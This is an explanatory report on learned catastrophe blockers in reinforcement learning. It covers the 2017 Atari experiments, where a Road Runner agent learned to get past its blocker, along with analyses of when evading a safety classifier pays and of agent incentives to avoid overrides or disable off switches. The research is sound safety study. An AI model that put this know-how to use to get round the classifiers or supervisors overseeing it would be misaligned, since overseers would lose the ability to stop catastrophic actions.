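# Learned catastrophe blockers under optimization pressure from the agents they restrain

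## What a learned blocker is and what it stands in for

A learned catastrophe blocker is a safety device for artificial agents that learn by trial and error. It is a classifier that checks each action an agent is about to take and either allows or blocks it. Engineers train it on a record of the actions that a human overseer blocked because they would have been disastrous, and it then takes the overseer's place. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues described the best-known version in *Trial without Error* (2017) and tested it on Atari games.

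The agent keeps learning while the blocker restrains it, searching for behavior that gets more reward. If the classifier has a flaw, the agent may find it, and exploiting it may increase the agent's reward. Whether this happens depends on the details of the classifier, the agent and the task, so the report describes those first.

### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns how to act from a numerical signal called reward. At each step it observes the state of its environment (in Pong, the positions of the ball and paddles), takes an action, and receives a reward and the next state. Its policy is the rule that maps each state to an action or to a probability for every action. The agent isn't told which actions are right, so it has to try them, and training shifts the policy towards actions that were followed by high reward.

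Researchers usually write the environment as a Markov decision process, a tuple (S, A, T, R, γ). S is the set of states and A the set of actions. T gives the probability of each next state, R gives the reward, and the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training looks for the policy π with the highest expected return:

J(π) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

To find good actions, an agent must explore, which means sometimes taking actions whose value it does not yet know. Exploration does little harm in a video game, where a lost life only restarts the level, but on a road it can kill someone. Saunders and colleagues were concerned with model-free agents, which have no internal model of their environment and so cannot predict what an unfamiliar action will do. Such an agent learns to avoid a disastrous action only after trying it, or a similar one, and receiving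 a bad reward. It may also forget what it learned. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders described a car that learns not to run people over, then gathers so much experience of running nobody over that it forgets why, and has to relearn by running someone over again.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that most learning methods with formal guarantees assume the learner can recover from every mistake. Without that assumption, an agent that learns only from its own actions cannot tell whether a new action is safe without trying it, because "any untried action could lead to paradise or disaster". *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) treats this as the basic obstacle for the field of safe exploration, and *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) calls safe exploration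 with no prior knowledge of the environment "almost impossible".

So the knowledge has to come from outside. Engineers can train the agent in a simulator first, but the tasks where safety matters most tend to involve people, who are hard to simulate. They can start by training the agent to imitate a human, but any deviation from the human could be unsafe, and later reinforcement learning can bring back catastrophic behaviour. They can also give the agent a supervisor.

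Plaut and colleagues worked out what a supervisor can guarantee. Their agent may ask a mentor what to do, and it should ask less and less often as time goes on. In general this fails: an algorithm either keeps asking at a constant rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. It succeeds when the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense and when safety carries over between similar situations. They call the second condition local generalization. If μ(x, y) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe with action y in situation x, and m(x) is the mentor's action there, they require

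|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

for some constant L. In words, using in x what the mentor did in x′ costs little safety if x and x′ are close. A learned blocker rests on a similar hope, since it extends a human's decisions to situations that the human never saw. But the agent in the theorem can go on asking whenever it meets something new, and in the Atari scheme the human leaves.

### The scheme step by step

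Saunders and colleagues called their method Human Intervention Reinforcement Learning. It built on *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which two of them, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Owain Evans, wrote with David Abel and John Salvatier. That paper's protocol blocked catastrophic actions while treating the agent as a black box.

Training begins with a fresh agent and a human who watches every step. The human sees the current state s and the agent's proposed action a before a reaches the environment. The human lets safe actions through. If the action looks catastrophic, the human vetoes it, sends a safe action a* in its place, and replaces the reward with a penalty r*, a negative number. Software stores every pair (s, a) with a label that records the human's decision.

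Engineers then use ordinary supervised learning to train a neural network to predict the label from the image on the screen and the proposed action. They set aside part of the record for testing, and once the network predicts the vetoes well on that part, it replaces the human as the blocker. It continues to check every action indefinitely, because an agent may still explore at random or forget what it has learned. It needs no access to the agent's inner workings, so engineers can also use it with a different agent.

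The handover to the blocker has a weakness because the test data come from the same early hours as the training data, when the agent was still clumsy. A better agent reaches states that it never reached while the human was supervising, and a good test score is weak evidence of how the blocker will perform in them. Saunders and colleagues noted this shift and suggested bringing the human back for further rounds, which would take more human labour.

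When the blocker vetoes an action, something must also determine what the agent does instead. Ideally the blocker would learn the human's substitutions too, but Saunders and colleagues used simpler rules in their experiments. In Pong, where the forbidden zone was the bottom of the screen, the blocker always substituted "Up". In Space Invaders, where the agent was not to shoot its own defensive barriers, the blocker kept the agent's movement and removed the "Fire" command. In Road Runner, it rejected the action and made the agent choose again, with a penalty for each rejected choice. Saunders and colleagues exempted the action with the lowest danger score from blocking so that the agent always had a move left. If every move was catastrophic, the blocker would therefore still have allowed one.

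A veto protects the world at the moment an action is proposed, whereas the penalty changes what the agent learns, so that by the end of training it should no longer propose the blocked actions. But the pattern of penalties also reveals which actions the blocker stops and which it allows.

The last design choice is the threshold, τ. The network scores each proposed action from 0 to 1, with higher scores for actions more like those the human vetoed, and the blocker stops any action that scores above τ. The blocker can miss a catastrophic action or raise a false alarm by stopping a safe one. A low τ gives few misses but many false alarms. If τ is extremely low, the agent can do almost nothing and so learns nothing. Saunders and colleagues proposed starting with τ very low and raising it until the agent could learn the task.

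A commercial system shows roughly how false alarms trade off against missed dangers. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can run with a classifier that checks its commands in place of a human. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a fast first stage, instructed to err on the side of blocking, stopped 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a second stage, which rechecks whatever the first flags, cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The miss rates are rough because they come from only 52 dangerous actions. This classifier follows written criteria and wasn't trained on a record of vetoes, but a blocker trained on vetoes faces the same tradeoff.

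Lowering the threshold τ helps only with catastrophes that the network scores as doubtful. If a catastrophe gets the same score as thousands of safe actions, no setting of τ will catch it without also blocking those actions.

### Harm, veto and imitation

A learned blocker stops actions that resemble those a person once stopped based on their own judgement about harm, so its connection to harm is indirect. Saunders and colleagues defined a catastrophic action as one that the overseer "deems unacceptable under any circumstances". This definition is practical because it doesn't require a formal definition of catastrophe. But it can hide the overseer's errors, because an action that injures a pedestrian doesn't count as catastrophic if the overseer failed to foresee the injury.

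For example, a car might learn to drive with a safety driver at the brake. The harm is the car striking someone, the veto is the driver braking, and the blocker is a network trained on camera images and a record of when the driver braked.

The driver may be looking in the mirror, or may not make out a person in dark clothes on an unlit road, and so fail to veto an action that causes harm. The driver may also veto a harmless action by braking hard for a plastic bag. Both mistakes put wrong labels in the record, and a network that copied the driver perfectly would copy them. The network can also make mistakes where the driver was right. People readily recognise a walking figure at night from reflective strips on its arms and legs, but if the record holds few such figures, the network may give a low danger score to a pattern of moving lights that a driver would have braked for.

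The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found something similar in commercial braking systems, reported in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). Its researchers drove three cars at 25 miles an hour towards an adult-sized dummy, varying its outfit and the lighting. When the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs, a Honda CR-V and a Mazda CX-5 did not slow down at all, with or without street lighting. A Subaru Forester stopped short of the dummy in every run but one. Later tests by the motoring organisation AAA had mixed results. *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving*, in the AASHTO Journal, reported that the systems avoided 60% of night-time impacts in 2025, up from none in 2019, but that the effect of high-visibility clothing ranged from better avoidance to complete failure of detection. The parallel is loose because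 these systems are not copies of one driver's braking, but they do show that a detector can miss exactly what a person finds easiest to see.

Human reviewers can also fail to veto most harmful actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session, approving or refusing the agent's commands. At one point in each session, the prompt showed a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts, which looks like the effect of habit. Anthropic's classifier stopped 89% of the same commands.

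Anthropic has a product to promote, but the human figure matters more here. A blocker trained on those testers' decisions would have learned mostly to approve dangerous commands. Anthropic's classifier could do better than the testers because its instructions did not come from their decisions. A blocker that purely imitates human decisions can improve on them only by smoothing out some of their inconsistency. In the Atari scheme, though, two of the designers did the overseeing themselves, applying a simple rule to a slowed-down game. Their vetoes probably matched the actual harm much more closely than those of a tester on the fiftieth prompt.

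A blocker is therefore a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people care about. Goodhart's law warns about proxies: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The idea goes back to a remark by the economist Charles Goodhart about monetary policy, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the reformulation and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it. It is too strong as a universal law. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. When the tail is long, pushing the measure up can harm the goal. Likewise, a blocker's average accuracy matters less than its worst errors and whether an agent can reach them.

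### Random errors and systematic misses

Two blockers with the same miss rate can differ completely in how much they offer to an agent that is learning. Suppose that each lets through one catastrophic action in a thousand, that the agent earns 10 when such an action passes, and that it loses 1 when the blocker stops it. In one blocker the misses are scattered without any pattern. An agent that keeps attempting catastrophic actions then earns, on average,

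0.001 × 10 − 0.999 × 1 ≈ −0.99

per attempt, and training soon discourages the attempts. In the other blocker all the misses are of one recognisable kind. An agent that has happened on this kind earns 10 every time.

The scattered misses are random errors, and the concentrated ones are systematic. A trained network is usually deterministic, so it will repeat even a "random" miss if it sees exactly the same image again. But images seldom repeat exactly, and the network classifies similar images correctly. When a miss is systematic, the network gets similar images wrong too, which gives the agent a general pattern to learn.

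Researchers who study image classifiers call this a blindspot. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) defines it as a set of images that share a concept a human would understand and on which the classifier does much worse than on the rest. *Domino* (2022) gives the example of a classifier that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. It does badly on collapsed lungs that doctors have not yet treated with a chest drain, a tube inserted into the chest. It also does badly on normal X-rays with a drain, as one would expect if it had learned to rely on the drain.

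Overall scores can hide such groups. The CR-V had earned an "advanced" rating in IIHS's earlier night-time tests, which used dummies in black shirts and blue trousers. Nobody can list in advance every coherent subset of real images that would need checking. Engineers can find and repair particular blindspots in a blocker, but it is much harder to show that none are left.

### A rule to pass and a score to maximise

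Much of the worry about proxies in reinforcement learning comes from reward models, which are networks trained to predict how highly people would rate an agent's behaviour. Training then pushes the agent to raise the predicted rating, so any error that inflates the rating increases the agent's reward, and a larger error increases it more.

A blocker enters training differently. Its natural formal home is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost function c and a limit d to the ordinary kind. The agent should

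maximise Jᴿ(π) subject to Jᶜ(π) ≤ d

where Jᴿ is the expected return and Jᶜ the expected total cost. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) deals with the case where nobody has written the cost down and an algorithm has to learn it. A blocker is a strict relative of this set-up, since it checks each action separately and enforces the limit itself.

The penalty gives the agent a reason to get an action's danger score below the threshold, but no reason to lower it further. If the threshold is 0.3, an action that scores 0.29 passes just as well as one that scores 0.01. Below the threshold, only the task reward can push the agent further into the region where the blocker is most wrong, and it does so only where a catastrophic action that passes also helps with the task.

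When a blocked action would help the agent, the agent may find a way around the block. The wiki entry *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a search that settles on option X because X scores well. If people forbid X, the search settles on the most similar option that the ban does not cover, which probably scores well for the same reason. The entry compares this with companies that respond to a new law by doing whatever barely satisfies its letter. According to the entry, the pattern requires a search that selects by results and a domain too rich for anyone to list all the neighbours of X. In noughts and crosses, one can forbid the centre square and be certain that no other square is equivalent to it, but most real tasks offer no such certainty.

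### The argument in five premises

The worry about learned blockers can now take the form of an argument with five premises:

1. The blocker has systematic misses.
2. Some of these misses pay the agent more than its safe options do.
3. The learning algorithm reinforces what passes and pays.
4. The agent's search reaches these misses.
5. Nobody corrects the blocker first.

If all five premises hold, training finds a way around the blocker. The agent does not need to represent the blocker or intend to deceive it, because trying actions and repeating the ones that are rewarded is enough.

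None of the premises follows from the others, and the argument can fail at any one of them. A forbidden zone at the bottom of a screen may be so simple that the network learns it completely, leaving no systematic miss to find. A car that is blind to people wearing reflective strips has a terrible flaw, but it gains at most a few seconds by not braking for them, and under many reward schemes it gains nothing. The algorithm also matters. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) proves that some standard learning objectives lead to policies that ignore overrides, while others reward the agent for avoiding them. A profitable miss may require a long sequence of moves that random exploration would almost never produce. Engineers may also notice a new habit in the agent and retrain the blocker before the habit settles.

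The conclusion that the agent will form a habit is stronger than it needs to be to show that the blocker fails its original purpose, since Saunders and colleagues wanted agents to learn without a single catastrophe. That standard fails if the agent stumbles even once on a catastrophe the blocker misses, whether or not the action earns reward and whether or not the algorithm would have reinforced it. Correction afterwards comes too late. Premises 2 and 3 explain how such an accident becomes a policy, making catastrophes more frequent as training continues.

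Although the five premises are logically independent, multiplying a separate probability guess for each will underestimate the chance that all five hold if they tend to be true together. For example, a rich environment makes systematic misses more likely, and also makes it more likely that some of them benefit the agent. Similarly, a more capable agent searches further, and may do so faster than its overseers can follow.

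## The Atari experiments of 2017

Saunders and colleagues tested the scheme on three Atari games. The blocker stopped every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, but in Road Runner the agent found a way past it late in training.

### Three games and two baselines

An Atari agent harms nobody when it dies, so the researchers had to define what counted as a catastrophe. In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders, it was shooting the barriers that protect the agent. In Road Runner, where the player controls a bird chased by a coyote, it was losing a life on Level 1.

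The agent could avoid each of these catastrophes at the last moment. For example, a Pong paddle about to enter the forbidden zone can move up instead. Losing a point in Pong, by contrast, may be due to a decisive mistake made hundreds of frames earlier. Choosing catastrophes of this kind made the overseer's job easier, because the overseer only had to see a catastrophe coming and did not need to be good at the game. It also suited a blocker that judges one action at a time.

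The human oversaw a new agent for 4.5 hours. The blocker, a convolutional neural network (a type of network designed for images), then replaced the human for 12 to 24 hours, while the game ran at normal speed and the agent kept learning.

The researchers compared this agent with two others. One had no oversight and caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. The other had a human blocking its actions at first, but afterwards it received only a penalty for each catastrophe. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the most an agent could earn in an episode, so the agent could never gain overall by causing a catastrophe. The Space Invaders comparison was weaker because the learning algorithm there cut every reward to +1 or −1.

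### Pong and Space Invaders

In both games the blocked agent caused no catastrophes and still learned to play well. The blocked agents improved faster than the penalised ones and reached much better scores, even though replacing an agent's actions in effect changes the rules, which might have made the games harder to learn.

The researchers then tested the Pong blocker on agents that had not been used to train it. Some used the original learning algorithm, A3C, with different networks and settings. Another used a different algorithm, Double DQN. The last was a "catastrophe loving" agent, which the researchers had earlier rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The blocker stopped every catastrophe that the agents attempted, without keeping them from mastering the game.

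This result is the strongest evidence against the worry about learned blockers. The handover is weak because an agent's later behaviour differs from the behaviour in the record. The researchers replaced the agent entirely, in one case with an agent that habitually attempted catastrophes, and the blocker still worked. If a blocker has no systematic misses, the first premise of the argument is false, and it doesn't matter how widely the agent searches.

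The catastrophe, the paddle moving too low, was extremely easy to recognise because it depended only on the paddle's height and the direction of its next move. Most real dangers depend on more variables. About 120 examples of catastrophes were enough to train a network with two small convolutional layers.

The agents also had little to gain by getting past the blocker. Ordinary Pong gives no points for visiting the bottom of the screen. The catastrophe-loving agent had learned to go there in a modified game that rewarded it for doing so, but that reward had apparently stopped by the time of the test. The test therefore shows that the blocker could withstand a great many attempts, but not whether it would have held if training had kept rewarding the attempts that succeeded. In Space Invaders, a player can gain an advantage by shooting a slit in the barrier and firing through it from behind,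 but the agent did not appear to use this trick, and forbidding it did not hurt the agent's score.

In Space Invaders, the agent starts on the left of the screen. Once the human had blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier, where it received no penalties, and for many episodes it never went under the other two barriers. The record therefore contained almost no examples of the agent shooting at them. The researchers estimated that waiting for enough examples would take 70 hours, so they started some episodes with the agent in the centre or on the right.

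An agent that learns to avoid vetoes can thus leave gaps in the record used to train the blocker. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) reports a similar evasion in a simulated lunar lander. The overseer stopped the lander whenever it came down too fast near the ground, and an agent trained only to avoid these stops learned to stay away from the ground. Agents in the Atari scheme also receive the game's own reward, which normally draws them back to the task, but in Space Invaders it did not do so soon enough to fill the gaps in the record.

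### Road Runner

Road Runner was already known for a flaw in its scoring. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) lists it among the games with a "score exploit", a way to maximise the score without achieving the game's stated objective. It also classes Road Runner as a game where simple random exploration is enough to find a high-scoring policy. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017) reports that agents typically learn an exploit in this game that looks very unlike human play. Such cases are common. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects examples and points out that a score designed for human players is only a proxy for what researchers want an agent to learn.

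In the Road Runner exploit, the agent dies at a precise moment on Level 1 and then repeats part of the level, which earns it more points than going on to Level 2. A blocker that prevented every death on Level 1 would remove the exploit.

At first the blocker seemed to be working, and deaths were rare. But after about 16 million frames, the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Saunders and colleagues watched videos of the agent and found that the blocker still prevented the usual exploit, but the agent had learned another. The agent ran along the upper edge of the screen into the right-hand corner and stayed there until the coyote killed it. In preliminary experiments, agents had found different gaps in an earlier version of the blocker.

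The death rate had also spiked a few times before the exploit appeared. The agent's reward fell during those spikes, so the deaths the blocker missed were not increasing the reward, and the spikes passed. The exploit, which did increase the reward, lasted. The second and third premises of the argument predict this pattern, but the evidence comes from a single training run.

None of this required the agent to know that the blocker existed. The researchers describe the agent's exploration as a random search for adversarial examples, meaning inputs that cause a classifier to make a mistake. The agent also had less visual detail than the blocker, since it saw the game in grey images of 42 by 42 pixels while the blocker used larger colour ones. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) describes the same process in robots trained with a classifier that recognises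 success. The robot's policy can reach states unlike any in the classifier's training data, which the classifier then wrongly labels as successes. In that case the classifier itself supplies the reward, so the policy is rewarded for each such mistake.

To repair the blocker, the researchers searched its 20,000 frames of training data for wrong labels, spent 20 minutes correcting them and retrained it. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 for the agent with no oversight. The 0.002 average is lower than the peak, presumably because it includes the period before the exploit, when deaths were rare. This result suggests that a blocker an agent has learned to get around may need only a modest correction, and that someone observing the agent can discover that the blocker needs correcting.

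A rate of 0.0001 deaths per frame still means about 1,600 deaths in 16 million frames, when the aim was zero. The repair also came after the agent had died many times. The first blocker had appeared to work for millions of frames before it failed, so a low death rate in one later run is limited evidence that the new blocker had no gap the agent could exploit for reward.

The cause of the failure is also uncertain. Saunders and colleagues say only that the position at the top of the screen, which looks different from other positions, "presumably fooled" the network. The repair worked, which suggests that wrong labels were at least part of the problem. But they did not report retraining the network on the uncorrected labels, so some of the improvement might have come from retraining alone.

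In Road Runner, the blocker always let through the action with the lowest danger score, so an agent trapped in a corner could die by an action that the network had correctly scored as dangerous. This may also explain some of the deaths that remained after the repair. Better labels would not have prevented deaths of this kind.

Comparing the three games does not show whether the blocker failed in Road Runner because the catastrophe was harder to recognise or because it earned reward, since Road Runner differed from the other two games in both respects. The unrewarded spikes suggest that difficulty was enough to cause misses, and the later exploit suggests that reward made one of them permanent.

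In the shorter conference version of the paper, Saunders and colleagues reported Pong and Space Invaders but left out Road Runner, and they concluded that the scheme could prevent artificially defined catastrophes in Atari games.

### Why the penalised agents kept causing catastrophes

In all three games, the agents that were penalized but not blocked learned to cause far fewer catastrophes. But their catastrophe rate never seemed to approach zero, even in the games where the penalty outweighed everything the agent could earn.

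Saunders and colleagues investigated this in Pong by counting how often the blocked agent still attempted a catastrophe after it had learned the game. They considered two explanations for these attempts. One was that the agent chose its actions partly at random, so it would occasionally take a very unlikely one. The other was that continued training might be undoing what the agent had learned. To separate these, they switched off the randomness, the learning, or both. The table gives the number of attempted catastrophes per episode.

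| How the agent chose actions | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by their probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness while the agent was still learning raised the catastrophe rate. Turning off learning cut the rate by three quarters, and turning off both brought it to zero. The researchers also tracked the probability that the agent's policy gave to a catastrophic action. Long after the agent had mastered the game, this probability still varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

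They concluded that the main cause was catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose what it learned earlier as it trains on new data. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) explains how this affects reinforcement learning. An agent that kept a separate entry for every state in a table would never forget a catastrophe. A neural network uses the same weights for all states, so each update can change its estimates for states it is not visiting. As the agent gets better at avoiding catastrophes, they make up a shrinking share of its training data. Eventually almost nothing in the data keeps the estimates for catastrophic states low, and the policy can drift back towards them.

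A larger penalty does not solve this problem, because a penalty affects learning only while the penalized experience remains in the training data. Lipton and colleagues instead trained a second network to predict imminent catastrophes and subtracted its prediction from the agent's estimates of future reward. They kept a permanent store of dangerous states and drew half of the second network's training examples from it.

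Later work has found forgetting in other settings. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, trained agents on five simulated control tasks and found that an unblocked agent kept causing catastrophes after its performance had levelled off, despite a 100-point penalty for each one. Unlike the Pong analysis, their study did not test separately for randomness. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents on four parking tasks in turn. The popular algorithm PPO forgot earlier tasks, while SAC, which learns from a store of past experience, retained them as long as the store held enough old samples.

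Algorithms designed for safety can also forget what they learned. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026), an agent trained to respect a safety limit began violating it when its task changed from operating a faucet to pressing a button, even though the definition of safety stayed the same. Violations rose again when the agent returned to the button task.

The Atari blocker did not forget its unsafe examples because nobody updated it after the handover. Designers who keep training a safety classifier alongside the agent have to guard against forgetting, since a better agent produces fewer unsafe examples. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) keeps unsafe examples in a separate store and continues to train on them. *FAITH* (2026) also retains old unsafe examples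 to prevent forgetting.

A fixed blocker retains its mistakes as well as its knowledge, and an agent that forgets what it has learned will keep testing it. Even in Pong, where catastrophes brought no benefit, the trained agent attempted about one every hundred episodes. In *Q&A with William Saunders*, Saunders said he hoped an agent would eventually learn not to propose blocked actions and then be safe to deploy. The Pong figures support this for an agent that has stopped learning and always takes its most probable action, but an agent that continues to learn would still need the blocker.

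### Later tests of the scheme

Several later experiments also found that learned blockers missed catastrophes, but none reproduced the Road Runner pattern, in which an agent's reward and death rate rise together.

Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, trained agents in small grid worlds that each contained a goal and one square of lava. They trained the blocker on recorded outcomes instead of human vetoes. Then they stopped all learning and tested the agent and blocker together in new grids. The blocker reduced the number of times the agent walked into lava, but not to zero. The agent was no longer learning, so it could not have searched for ways around the blocker. The remaining failures therefore show how much can go wrong just because a situation is new.

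*Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019) found a wide gap between a blocker's test score and its performance in use. A human with veto power oversaw the first 1,000 steps, and then a blocker took over. In a game about crossing an island without falling into the water, blockers with this much training caught at least 96% of the catastrophic actions in the test data. Yet an agent using a standard learning method had 157 catastrophes with a blocker, compared with 188 without one. In a simpler grid world, the blocker reduced the total from 162 to 54. The researchers had deliberately used blockers that were not fully trained, and they suggested that such blockers struggle in states the agent has never visited. They reported only totals, so it is unclear whether the agents were learning to exploit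 the blocker's misses. The agents had little reason to do so, because falling into the water did not help them reach their goal.

Newer classifiers still have this problem. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) tested a learned hazard classifier on the actions that trained agents took and found that it let through a "non-negligible fraction" of the unsafe ones.

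Xu and colleagues came closest to repeating the original experiment. They adapted the 2017 scheme to their five control tasks, and it worked well only where the agent could avoid a catastrophe at the last moment. In one version of a task, the blocker protected a puck that could stop within a single step. In another version, the puck needed about twelve steps to stop from full speed, so by the time the blocker detected the danger, no available action could prevent the collision. This kind of failure can happen even if the agent never searches for a way around the blocker.

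Xu and colleagues also ran a test in which the blocker's misses lowered the agent's score. They used their own version of the scheme, in which the blocker also checks predicted future states, and removed the penalty for blocked actions. They calculated that an agent trained with a perfect blocker would score about 50 on average when tested without protection, because it would never have learned that the forbidden area was dangerous. The real blocker sometimes let the agent into the area, where it lost 100 points. The agent learned from these losses to stay away and scored above 50. Misses had the opposite effect in Road Runner, because dying there earned points and the agent learned to do it.

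## When getting past the blocker pays the agent

In Road Runner, the agent earned points from deaths the blocker failed to prevent, while in Pong it earned nothing for being at the bottom of the screen. An agent learns to exploit the blocker's mistakes only if doing so earns more reward than its safe options (premise 2) and the learning algorithm reinforces rewarded actions that the blocker lets through (premise 3). Premise 2 can be checked with simple arithmetic. Premise 3 depends on the algorithm, because some algorithms don't take a supervisor's vetoes into account.

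### The pay-off condition

Suppose an agent proposes a catastrophic action, and the blocker misses such actions with probability m. If the action passes, the agent earns G more than its best safe option would have earned. If the blocker stops it, the agent takes a safe action instead and pays a penalty P. On average the attempt changes the agent's reward by

mG − (1 − m)P

so it pays when mG > (1 − m)P, which is the same as m > P / (P + G). This assumes that the substituted action is as good as the agent's best safe option. If it is worse, the shortfall adds to P.

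Take a miss rate of 1%, a gain of 10 and a penalty of 100. If the errors are random, an attempt is worth

0.01 × 10 − 0.99 × 100 = −98.9

The agent loses about 99 each time, and the blocker would have to miss more than 91% of attempts before they paid.

Suppose instead that the same 1% consists of systematic misses. Catastrophic actions come in a hundred equally common kinds, and the blocker stops every action of 99 kinds and none of the remaining kind. For that kind, m is 1, so the penalty term disappears and the agent earns 10 every time. Raising the penalty to a million would not deter an agent that sticks to this kind, because it never incurs the penalty.

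The average miss rate therefore doesn't determine whether getting past the blocker benefits the agent, and it can change even when the blocker stays the same. As penalties discourage the 99 kinds of attempt that the blocker stops, the kind that passes makes up more of the remaining attempts, and the share of attempts that succeed climbs from 1% towards 100%.

A large penalty still helps against partial weaknesses. If the blocker misses some kind of catastrophe half the time, the agent loses an average of 45 points per attempt in this example. With a penalty of 1,000, the agent would gain only from kinds that the blocker misses more than 99% of the time. But false alarms limit how large the penalty can be. If the blocker wrongly stops 5% of safe actions, a penalty of 100 makes the agent lose an average of 5 points per safe action, which may be more than the action earns. *Designing Effective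 Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) accounts for false alarms in calculating a language model's incentives under a simulated monitor that made random errors 10% of the time. Cheating was worth 0.8 on average, and an honest attempt was worth about 1.25.

If a blocked attempt carries no penalty, an agent that maximises reward should attempt a catastrophe at every opportunity, even when the blocker's misses are random. A failed attempt loses no reward, and one attempt in a hundred succeeds and gains 10.

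The gain G must be net of the manipulation cost, which is whatever the agent gives up by changing its behaviour so that the blocker lets it through. G also depends on how good the agent's safe options are, which changes as the agent learns. In Road Runner, the agent benefited from dying on Level 1 because, as Saunders and colleagues explain, Level 2 takes a long time to master. An agent that had mastered Level 2 might have gained nothing by dying. In Pong, G was zero, so no miss rate would have made an attempt worthwhile.

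### When the executed action is not the chosen one

Even when getting past the blocker would benefit the agent, training won't necessarily teach it to do so, because learning algorithms differ in how they treat actions the blocker has replaced.

Langlois and Everitt model this with a modified-action Markov decision process, which adds one component to the ordinary kind:

(S, A, T, P_A, R, γ)

The new component, P_A(a | π, s), is the probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent's policy is π. With no supervisor, it equals π(a | s), the probability that the agent chooses a. A blocker that always substitutes the same safe action a* moves all the probability of blocked actions to a*. Under the Road Runner rule, the agent chooses again until an action passes, so P_A is roughly the agent's policy with the blocked actions removed and the other probabilities scaled up to sum to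 one.

Langlois and Everitt call the agent's own policy virtual and the resulting pattern of executed actions empirical. The two are the same unless the agent's actions are overridden. Overrides also make several standard ways of stating the goal of learning, which are otherwise equivalent, lead to different policies.

The most direct goal is to choose the policy with the highest expected return J(π), measured with the overrides in place. Evolution strategies do this by trying many slightly different policies and keeping those with the highest return. The supervisor's overrides affect return like everything else in the environment, so a policy that avoids overrides that would lower its return scores higher and is kept.

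Q-learning works differently. It estimates a value Q(s, a), the total discounted reward that follows if the agent executes a in state s and then acts as well as possible. These values satisfy

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

where s′ is the next state. P_A does not appear in this equation. The reward belongs to the action that was actually executed, and the maximum ranges over all actions in the next state, including those that the supervisor would stop. Langlois and Everitt prove that the solution is therefore the best policy for a world without overrides. When a blocker replaces an action, the agent learns something about the replacement and nothing about the action it proposed.

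Sarsa, named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action, replaces the maximum with the value of one particular next action:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[Q(s′, a′)]

When a supervisor can override the agent, the next action a′ in Sarsa's update can mean two things. In virtual Sarsa, it is an action drawn from the agent's own policy, and the algorithm ignores overrides just as Q-learning does. In empirical Sarsa, it is the action executed after any override, so the value of a state reflects the overrides that lie ahead. But the agent still picks its current action by comparing Q-values as if that action were certain to be executed. It can therefore learn to avoid states where the supervisor will interfere, but it can't learn to choose an action because the supervisor would allow it. Empirical Sarsa's equations also don't always have a solution.

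Langlois and Everitt distinguish two incentives an agent can have. One is to move to states where overrides restrict it less, for example by disabling an off switch. The other is to choose actions, or even shape its policy, so that no override occurs. Direct reward maximisation creates both incentives, empirical Sarsa creates only the first, and Q-learning and virtual Sarsa create neither.

### Four algorithms under one supervisor

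Langlois and Everitt tested these predictions in a tiny environment with a flawed reward function. The agent chooses whether to do a task for real or in a simulation, and it gets more reward for the real task. In either place it can complete the task as intended or exploit the flaw for an extra point. If the agent chooses the real task, a supervisor first checks whether the agent's policy would exploit the flaw in the simulation. If it would, the supervisor aborts the task and the agent receives a large penalty.

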